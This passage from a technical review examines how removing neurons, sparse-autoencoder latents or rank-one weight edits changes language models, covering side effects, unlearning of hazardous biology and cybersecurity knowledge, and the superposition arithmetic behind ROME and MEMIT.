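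In a related experiment, the same team took neurons that respond to Hindi in its own script but not in Latin letters, and set them to their average values on English text. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value because the model had started writing fluent English, although such a drop would normally indicate a large improvement. In the larger Llama-3-8B, ablating the equivalent neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74. A developer who looked only at the direction of the change would draw opposite conclusions about the two models, even though both had become worse at Hindi.

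In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) selected neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that acts. They zeroed these neurons' weights, fine-tuned each model to answer questions about who did what, and scored its answers about agents. The score fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in their two smallest models and rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, but repeated runs on GPT-2 and another family, Pythia, also showed the deletion becoming less harmful as models grew. Because the models could adapt during fine-tuning, this test is milder than deleting neurons from a finished model.

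### Separating two meanings of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) made the cleanest removal in this group of studies. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, they looked at words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations on the two meanings, divided by its standard deviation. They called a neuron "sense-selective" if it scored above 2, which fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons did, and "sense-blind" if it scored below 0.5 but was still fairly active on the word.

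GPT-2 distinguished the meanings correctly 73% of the time. Setting the sense-selective neurons to their average activations lowered this by 8 percentage points, while doing so for the same number of sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

A further test, with 53 words and 142 neurons per group, checked whether removing neurons could disrupt one meaning of a word without disrupting the other. Removing the neurons for the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences that used that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences that used the first. Removing the neurons for the first meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the second. The 0.55 increase could be noise, because removing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 on the same sentences. Choosing neurons this way also has less advantage in larger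 models. Removing sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing sense-blind ones in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

Deleting the sense-blind neurons did almost nothing, even though they serve both meanings, whereas deleting neurons with two uses caused most of the damage in the gender and reward-model studies. The results differ because of what the tests measured. A neuron that responds equally to both meanings of "bank" can't help the model choose between them, while one that promotes "she" helps whether the subject is a nurse or a woman. A side effect therefore depends on both whether two mechanisms share a neuron and whether the mechanism that should survive needs what the neuron supplies.

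### How many jobs a neuron has

Researchers long expected neuron deletion to work badly because so many neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions. Anthropic (2023) illustrated this view with a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 dispute how common such neurons are, but their implications for removal are less clear because most of them did not measure the effects of removal.

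Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They tested whether the behaviour survived when every neuron outside the set was fixed at its average, and whether it disappeared when the neurons inside the set were fixed at their averages instead. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The same result takes as many sparse autoencoder latents, which many researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were too tangled. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they examined the combined output of a whole block of neurons, which takes about a hundred times as many parts.

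The second check, a removal, succeeded, but all the test sentences came from four simple templates. A behaviour can depend on a few neurons that other behaviours also use. If the 200 neurons also help with French or arithmetic, this test would not have revealed it.

Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main role, counting each sign separately, is more directly relevant to removal. If the same share held for a set of 200 neurons, each acting through one sign, about 20 would lack a single main role. Cammarata also reports that the share depends on the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Developers may therefore have some control over how many of their models' neurons have one main role.

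A neuron with one main role can also have others. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" that has a rare "Tornado" mode. Deleting it to weaken a model's knowledge of Colorado would also affect how the model handles some text about tornadoes, and a retain set would probably contain too few examples of such text to show the damage.

Shone and Dunlap's figure of at most about 1% is even easier to misread, because it counts only cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. A neuron that supports two unrelated concepts at different times, such as the "John" neuron, doesn't add to the figure, but deleting it removes its support for both. Shone and Dunlap also found that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represent concepts related to it. This makes the fact easier to interpret, but suggests that deleting those neurons would damage neighbouring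 facts.

The side effects of removing a neuron also depend on how much text the neuron affects. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token and zeroed the rest. In one model that routes each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) held the loss to the same limit in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

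If a model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, then it keeps the average neuron on 21.5% of tokens. Deleting such a neuron would change the computation on about a fifth of tokens, even if most of the changes were too small to notice. Each neuron could still have one clear role, as long as many of the roles are broad.

The dispute is mainly about whether people can understand neurons. But for someone who wants to delete a neuron, its role must also be as narrow as the behaviour they want to remove. Suppose a neuron's only role is to promote female words. It would be easy to understand, but deleting it to stop a model from assuming that nurses are women would be a mistake, because it would also suppress female words where they are correct.

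### Superposition or real dependence

Deleting a neuron can damage a second behaviour for two reasons. In superposition, the behaviours share only the neuron, like the athletes in the six-neuron network. Removing a finer part, such as one athlete's share of the weights, can then spare the rest. The behaviours may instead rely on the same knowledge or the same step of computation, in which case any edit that removes it will harm both, however precise the edit is.

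Much of the gender result looks like real dependence. One neuron in Olmo's last layer promotes words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" and suppresses "she", "her" and "woman". Veloso and Schütze found that it was among the most important neurons for predicting pronouns, whether the prompt contained a name, a word like "sister" or a stereotyped occupation. All of these predictions depend on it because they all end in a choice between "she" and "he". To remove only the stereotype, a developer would have to break the earlier link from "nurse" to "female".

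Veloso and Schütze also traced the connections between parts of Llama and found the smallest set that could reproduce most of the model's stereotypical answers about gender. With all other connections disabled, that set fully reproduced the model's performance on factual prompts in which a pronoun revealed the gender. The researchers accurately describe the two behaviours as entangled, but this doesn't mean that training put two unrelated behaviours in the same connections to save space.

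Ait Hou and Hwa offer a way to measure part of the difference. They compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. If a network's neurons overlapped mainly because of superposition, two unrelated meanings of "bank" should have no special tendency to use the same neurons. But pairs with the same word and different meanings overlapped more than pairs with different words and the same meaning, in all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They express the excess as a ratio:

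R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

An R of zero means that a word's form and meaning contribute equally to the overlap, and higher values mean that form contributes more. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Some of what researchers had counted as superposition was therefore the model processing a word's form before its meaning. But correcting for this reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic.

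Tanwar and Atanasova tried to answer this question for reward models by transplanting activations. They copied the activations of the neurons common to both goals into the model trained for both, first from the helpful model and then from the harmless model. If the neurons served both goals in the same way, the two transplants should have pushed the results in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and opposition as −1. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which suggests a conflict. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, which is little evidence either way.

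Even the clear half of that result doesn't establish superposition, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over whether to answer a risky request. The two models could therefore push a neuron in opposite directions even if it represented only "this answer is a refusal".

Where a developer should look for damage depends on whether it comes from real dependence or superposition. Real dependence harms behaviours related to the target, which a developer can often guess and test in advance. Superposition can harm unrelated knowledge, such as who wrote a Gospel. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to remove the target again using a finer part of the network. If the other behaviour now survives, it didn't depend on the target. If it is damaged again, the dependence may be real, or the finer part may still have been the wrong one to remove.

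## Removing the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction in activation space, and people can often interpret it as a single concept. Removing a latent should therefore be more selective than removing a neuron. For example, if the dictionary has separate latents for nurses and women, a developer should be able to remove one and keep the other.

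### How an edit works

Suppose a developer wants to remove latent j at one layer, where the model's activation vector is h. The edit has four steps:

1. Encode. The SAE computes z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E), which lists the strengths of all the latents. On any one input, most of them are zero.
2. Alter. The developer replaces z_j with a new value, z_j′. Setting it to zero is ablation. Setting it to a chosen value, usually a negative one, is clamping.
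3. Decode. The SAE turns the list back into an activation vector, W_D z′ + b_D. Column j of W_D is the latent's direction, d_j.
4. Pass on. The next layer receives the result in place of h.

Even without an edit, the decoded vector differs from h, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The developer can discard this reconstruction error or add it back. Adding it back cancels everything except the edit:

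h′ = h + (z_j′ − z_j)d_j

If the developer discards the reconstruction error, the measured effect includes damage from poor reconstruction as well as the effect of removing the latent, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing a reconstruction that includes the latent with one that lacks it. This comparison works for an experiment, but users of a model that ran with the error discarded would experience damage from both the removal and the poor reconstruction.

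When the autoencoder's reconstruction error is added back, removing a latent has side effects only on inputs that activate it, because other inputs pass through unchanged. This is an advantage over deleting a direction on every input, which did a lot of harm in the athlete network.

### What overlapping directions do

On those inputs, the edit still changes other features. For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The input contains the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so the activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the SAE recovers these strengths perfectly, and that a later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

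| Value of latent 1 | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no edit) | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| −0.6 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| −10 | (−9.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 6.28 |

Setting latent 1 to zero changes the readings of features 2 and 3, although their latents are unchanged. It also leaves feature 1 with a reading of 0.6, which comes from its overlap with feature 2. Setting latent 1 to −0.6 instead removes that reading. Setting it to −10 also erases the reading of feature 2, which should have been kept, and gives feature 3 a strong reading although the input does not contain it. When latent j changes from z_j to z_j′, feature k's reading before the ReLU changes by (z_j′ − z_j)(d_j·d_k), so the side effects there grow in proportion to the change in the latent.

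In trained models, overlap between latents' directions predicts only part of the disturbance. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took 300 latents in each of four models, added one unit of each latent's direction to the residual stream, and counted how many latents changed in a later layer. In GPT-2 small, latents whose directions lay close to many others disturbed more latents (rank correlation 0.47). In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the strength of the direction's direct effect on the output tokens (correlation 0.46). Duan added directions instead of removing them, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

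### The first test on hazardous knowledge

Most later work on this kind of removal builds on Farrell, Lau and Conmy's *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They used two small Gemma models from Google and the biology part of WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the smaller model, gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

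They first edited a single latent that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The model gave the right answer, A, a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero or −5 made no noticeable difference. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and at around −20 the model chose C with a probability above 0.99. The latent's highest natural value in the biology data was only 10.88. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed about the same until the latent was clamped below −30.

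The edit changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders. But the model had become confidently wrong, whereas a model without the knowledge would guess at random and spread its answers over all four options.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in gemma-2-2b-it, choosing latents that were rarely active on Wikipedia text and often active on hazardous biology. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights so that hazardous text produces activations along a random direction while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. Clamping reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions but raised the loss less on web text, which rarely activates biology latents.

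As a control, Farrell and colleagues tested whether the latents' own directions mattered by clamping a randomly chosen latent whenever a biology latent fired. This made the unlearning much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it but worked about as well as clamping the biology latents in gemma-2b-it. The biology latents in gemma-2b-it may therefore have served only to detect the topic, with a large change to the activations in any direction being enough to disrupt the answer.

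### Why zeroing can fail when a negative value works

Zeroing one latent leaves any information about the same concept elsewhere in the activation. In the small example, this was the reading of 0.6. In a real model, the information can also lie in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent.

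Zeroing is also a small change. If a latent's value is 5, zeroing subtracts 5 units of its direction, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 25. The sudden switch from A to C is also consistent with the stable regions researchers have found in the residual stream.

Clamping a latent to a large negative value is different from removing it. Standard SAEs don't allow negative latents, so they store opposites such as "male" and "female" as separate entries (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025, *AbsTopK*). If the model represents gender along one axis, a large negative value for "female" could push it towards "male" instead of leaving gender out. Much of the effect of clamping is therefore probably spoofing, meaning that it inserts false information instead of only removing information, and this may be why the method works here.

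Ablating a latent sometimes has no effect because the latent was not driving the behaviour being tested. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar words. The features come from an SAE-like network that approximates the model's neuron blocks. When asked the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features that produce computer codes for colours. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

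A developer who removed that feature to stop the model from naming the colour would therefore have failed and also damaged the model's colour codes. If the developer had tested only the grass question, they would have seen the failure but missed the damage.

Looking at a feature's connections helps with the choice but doesn't settle it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the text that activates each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the later features that each connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each directly promotes improved it to 0.355.

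Removing the same latent can also have different effects on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that this rarely shifted the output in one consistent direction. The effects varied most for latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt, because what these latents promote depends on the prompt's contents. Success on a few test prompts is therefore only weak evidence that removing a latent will work on others.

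### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Several later methods limit side effects by editing on fewer inputs. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two such methods on Gemma-2-2B. "Clamp Prime" clamps biology latents only when they exceed a small threshold. "Refusal Clamp" leaves the biology latents unchanged, but when any of ten of them fires, it sets a latent associated with refusing requests to −500. In a small adversarial test, the resulting model produced gibberish.

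Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use the whole prompt to decide whether to clamp the selected latents. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, computes the share of tokens that activate at least one of these latents. It clamps them on every token only if this share is higher than on 95% of ordinary texts, so a stray biology word in a history question no longer triggers the edit.

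*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a method that monitors latents instead of editing them. ARIA trains a simple classifier on how often and how strongly latents fire while the model writes. When the classifier detects the forbidden topic, the model answers "I don't know."

The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, before and after each method. All the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

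| Study, model and topic | Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, biology | RMU | 58.6% → 31.5% | 57.1% → 58.3% |
| | Clamp Prime | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| | Refusal Clamp | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B-it, biology | Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 100% → 59.2% | 100% → 99.0% |
| | RMU | 100% → 50.0% | 100% → 99.5% |
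| | Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cybersecurity | RMU | 32.8% → 28.2% | 36.0% → 32.2% |
| | ARIA | 32.8% → 0% | 36.0% → 35.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B-it, cybersecurity | RMU | 32.2% → 25.7% | 35.9% → 33.4% |
| | ARIA | 32.2% → 0% | 35.9% → 34.5% |

Scores from different studies are not comparable. Muhamed and colleagues' scores start at 100% because they kept only questions the model always answered correctly. Within their study, checking the whole prompt reduced the score on hazardous questions far more than plain clamping did, with no extra loss on MMLU. But the MMLU questions for their biology test covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. These should rarely trigger a biology detector, so harmless questions about viruses would have been a harder test.

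ARIA's scores of zero are less dramatic than they look, because both models started only seven or eight points above guessing and so had little measurable knowledge to lose. A model that always answers "I don't know" also scores lower than one that guesses at random. ARIA still lowers MMLU scores only slightly, and by less than RMU does.

A detector also limits side effects to the harmless inputs that trigger it, which may lose their answer entirely. Li and colleagues show that the average harm is at most the false-alarm rate times the worst possible harm, but an average can hide that all the false alarms fall on one kind of question. They traced some of ARIA's false alarms to a latent that responds to openings such as "The correct answer is". These were common in the cybersecurity training examples, so the classifier had learned a style of answering along with the topic.

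Work on image generators has moved in the same direction. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses latents to find the parts of an image that contain an unwanted concept, then replaces the activations there with ones from elsewhere in the same image. Unlike clamping, this keeps the activations within the model's normal range.

The choice of latents matters when a method removes their directions. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared suppressing 64 selected directions at each of three layers with suppressing the same number drawn at random from the dictionary. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 26.8% with the selected directions suppressed and 30.2% with the random ones suppressed. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was also lower with the selected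 directions suppressed, at 60.3% compared with 61.7%.

### Concepts that do not match latents

Removing latents cannot isolate a concept more precisely than the latents themselves do. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how well latents separate concepts in more than 200 SAEs, using a set of tests called *SAEBench*. One of the tests repeats Farrell and colleagues' negative clamping. Two others set latents to zero, which is stricter, because clamping a few latents to negative values can change an answer even when many other latents also carry the concept.

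Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers zero a small number of gender latents, typically 20, and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they zero the latents for one category and check whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

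As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, most SAE designs got worse at removing the spurious correlation, although they reconstructed the activations more accurately. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific concepts at several nested levels. Both tests apply classifiers to the SAE's output without running the rest of the language model, so they measure how well the dictionary separates concepts, but not side effects on the text the model generates.

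Karvonen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents, so removing only some of them leaves part of the concept in place. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of what a general one represents. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can represent a pig with one latent instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". Zeroing the mammal latent then misses pigs, while zeroing the pig latent also removes the information that pigs are mammals.

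Thousands of latents can be involved. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of latents that could change which country the model assigns to a city. In three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, the sets contained 2,828, 3,654 and 12,900 latents. They are this large partly because the search covered many cities and countries, but a developer could not check sets of this size by hand.

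Latents can also be too broad. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that SAEs often use one latent for correlated concepts, because they can then reconstruct their input well with fewer active latents. Suppressing that latent to remove one concept damages the others, as suppressing a shared neuron would.

### Removing groups of latents

If a concept is spread over many latents, the natural approach is to remove them together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) linked latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activations rose and fell together across a prompt. The groups often matched a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of".

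Here zeroing did work. The intact model named Beijing as China's capital with a probability of 97%. With the China group at zero, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so the edit had removed the country but not the information that the question called for a capital. Editing whole groups also worked better than editing single latents. Zeroing the group for one country and strengthening the group for another made the model answer for the new country 96% of the time, compared with 83% when only the most influential latent from each group was edited.

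Setting the latents to zero may have been enough because the groups ran through many layers, which left fewer other copies of the concept, and because the researchers discarded the reconstruction error at every layer, so no information could survive in it.

To measure side effects, they removed groups from one task and tested the model on all three tasks. The model had answered every question correctly before the removals. When they tested it on the task the groups came from, they left out questions that matched the removed groups.

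| Groups removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb forms | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the groups of latents for countries had almost no side effects, while removing those for verb tasks, such as finding a synonym or the past tense, damaged everything. The tasks were small, with 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs, and the researchers selected the groups partly by hand, favouring those whose removal had the expected effect. They also excluded latents active on more than 1% of tokens, after finding that removing them made the model's text incoherent. If a mechanism depends partly on these common latents, removing a group leaves that part in place.

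### Are latents cleaner to remove than neurons?

A clear advantage of editing latents is that the edit can leave the model exactly as it was on inputs that do not activate them. A good detector also ignores stray activations, which keeps the model unchanged on more inputs. Neurons fire on more inputs than latents do, so an edit to them is more likely to affect unrelated inputs.

The evidence is weaker for inputs on which the latent does fire. None of these studies compared the damage from removing the same behaviour through neurons and through latents. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about as many latents as neurons. A finer dictionary also can't remove a real dependence, such as the one that seems to link gender stereotypes to factual gender.

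For hazardous knowledge, the most useful comparison is with harmless questions from the same field. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a method that uses latents to guide fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. With RMU, the two scores fell to 34.5% and 67.8%. MMLU fell by about one point with CRISP and two with RMU. The advantage was less clear on cybersecurity, where CRISP removed more of the target knowledge but lowered MMLU by 2.3 points, compared with no loss under RMU.

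### The weights stay the same

Apart from CRISP, these methods normally edit activations while the model runs. Unlike a neuron, a latent has no output vector in the model that a developer could permanently zero, because the encoder that detects it belongs to a separate network. The SAE must run alongside the model, whose weights remain unchanged. Khoriaty and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can leave the edit out. This matters less when people can reach the model only through its developer's servers.

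A developer could instead delete the latent's direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream. This change would be permanent, but it would apply to every input and to every feature that overlaps with the direction, so the latent would lose its main advantage. In the small example, this corresponds to the row with −0.6, where feature 2 loses more than two-thirds of its original reading.

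CRISP makes the change permanent by training the weights so that the selected latents are less active on hazardous text. A second term in the loss keeps activations on harmless text close to the original. The fluency of the Llama model's writing about biology fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.56 under RMU. The training penalises only what the selected latents detect, so it could also succeed by moving the knowledge into other latents or into the reconstruction error, which the SAE does not capture.

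## Editing or erasing facts stored in shared weights

Editing methods change a model's answer about one fact by calculating and applying a small update to a weight matrix, chosen to disturb other facts as little as possible. The developer does not have to find an existing neuron or latent and delete it. The update is permanent and needs no second network. A few edits usually do little harm, but long series of edits have ruined models.

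### Weights as a store of keys and values

In a transformer's block of neurons, the activations form a vector k. A matrix of output weights, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. Editing methods treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the key comes from the end of the name, and later layers use information in the value to answer "French". This view comes largely from 2022 experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found that recalling a fact depends heavily on the neuron blocks in a few middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

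A key is a pattern across all the neurons in the block, and every fact goes through the same matrix. An edit therefore has to change Wk for one key and leave it alone for the rest. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, set out the formula behind two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT. Suppose the fact's key is kₑ and its new value is vₑ. Of all the matrices that return exactly vₑ for kₑ, the one with the smallest total squared error on the existing keys is

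Ŵ = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), where δ = vₑ − Wkₑ.

The edit vector δ is the new value minus the current one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys, which researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. C is largest in the directions where those keys are largest overall, so multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit towards directions where they are small. The added matrix has rank one, so its side effects follow the −(v·x)u rule for removing a rank-one piece, with the sign reversed.

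ROME edits one fact in one layer. MEMIT edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. MEMIT also balances error on the new facts against error on the old ones instead of fitting the new ones exactly.

The same approach can erase a fact if the new value makes the model answer "I don't know". Erasing all the facts about a person takes many keys, because the model can be asked about the person's birthplace, films or profession in many ways. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) found that edits calculated separately for each prompt often conflict, so some facts survive. Their method adds a penalty that keeps the edited activations for all the prompts close together. Overlap between keys helps with this kind of erasure as long as the edits agree.

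### How an edit reaches another fact

Let kⱼ be the key of a fact that the developer wants to keep. Applying the formula to kⱼ shows that its value changes by p(kₑ, kⱼ)δ, where

p(kₑ, kⱼ) = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ.

The coefficient p is the share of the edit that reaches the other fact. It is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone. It can also be negative. After n edits, the total change to fact j is

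p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ.

Each δ here is the difference between the new value and whatever the weights returned just before that edit.

Whitening makes p easier to interpret. It multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which spreads the keys equally in every direction, so that the sum of kkᵀ becomes the identity matrix. The coefficient p is then the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one.

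Suppose a block has only two neurons, and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whitening halves the first coordinate of every key and leaves the second unchanged. If the edited fact has the key (2, 2) and another fact has the key (2, 0), their whitened keys are (1, 2) and (1, 0). The dot product is 1 and the squared length of the edited key is 5, so p = 0.2. An edit that moves the first fact's value by (5, −10) also moves the second fact's value by (1, −2), a fifth as far. An edit that ignored C and used the unwhitened keys would move the second fact's value half as far as the first's.

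The share also depends on which fact the developer edits. Editing the second fact would pass the whole edit on to the first, because the second fact's whitened key has a squared length of only 1. Hu and colleagues measured a smaller asymmetry in GPT-2 small, where the coefficient is 0.94 from "Mac OS X 10.1" to "Windows 8.1" and 0.82 in the other direction.

A fact with enough noise margin may keep its answer even if a fifth of an edit reaches it.

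### Overlaps in trained models

Hu and colleagues calculated p for all pairs among 128 facts, in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model had some overlapping pairs. The distribution of p had a sharp peak at zero and long tails on either side. In Llama-3 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between the original keys did not.

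Hu and colleagues found that the peak was sharper in larger models, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution combines a narrow peak with long tails. They concluded that larger models store facts with less superposition. But kurtosis does not measure how much interference an edit causes, because it depends only on the distribution's shape and would stay the same if every overlap were halved or doubled.

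Whitening largely determines the typical size of the overlaps, so their size is not good evidence of tidier storage either. Whitened keys are spread equally over d directions, one for each neuron in the block. A typical key's overlap with other keys from the same text therefore has a root-mean-square size of about 1/√d, however the model arranges its facts. That is 0.018 for GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons per block, and 0.008 for GPT-J, which has 16,384. Overlaps would shrink as models widen even if nothing else about their storage changed.

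### Do the side effects add up?

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail, and that interference accumulates linearly. Linear growth requires the overlaps to have a consistent sign and the edit vectors to share a direction. Erasure edits may well share a direction, since they all push towards the same "I don't know", but the measured overlaps are centred on zero. If their signs are effectively random, the interference partly cancels and grows only with the square root of the number of edits.

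With GPT-J's typical overlap of 1/128 and edits of equal size, an unrelated fact moves by a fifth of an edit after about 26 edits and by a full edit after 128 if all the interference terms point the same way. If their signs are random, it takes about 655 edits to move a fifth as far and about 16,000 to move the full distance. Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT make models unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. Random interference could explain failure after hundreds of edits if a fifth of an edit is enough to change an answer, but it does not easily explain failure after dozens.

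Several things could speed up the failure without contradicting the measurements. Overlaps that average zero over all pairs can still be mostly positive for individual facts. The long tails of the overlap distribution also mean that a single edit can carry over almost entirely to another fact. Finally, the edits may grow, because each δ starts from weights that earlier edits have already disturbed, and a fact that has drifted far from its original value may need a larger edit.

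The paper's direct evidence that damage accumulates doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the experiment did not vary the overlap between the facts. Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) came closer to doing so. Editing methods normally take the key from the last token of the subject, which differs from one fact to the next. Liu and colleagues also tried taking it from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. After 300 edits to LLaMA3-8B, 96.8% of the subject-based edits worked, compared with 54.7% of the prompt-based ones. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 95.6% and 0%. Greater overlap does make editing fail sooner, but the overlap here came from a repeated word rather than a shortage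 of dimensions.

Those figures all come from edits that also penalise changes to previously edited facts. Without this penalty, even the subject-based edits had failed completely by 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty keeps the total change to the weights smaller, but the proof assumes that no two edits oppose each other. They chose this assumption about signs to match the steady growth of the damage, so the proof doesn't establish whether the overlaps that cause the damage have a consistent sign.

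Overlap between keys therefore causes side effects, as the formula implies. It is less clear that superposition is the fundamental cause, because keys can overlap for other reasons.

### Shared spelling can look like superposition

The highest overlaps that Hu and colleagues found in GPT-J's first layer are revealing. The coefficient was 1.00 for these pairs, among others:

- "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky"
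- "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud"
- "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1"
- "Kingdom of Afghanistan" and "Afghanistan"

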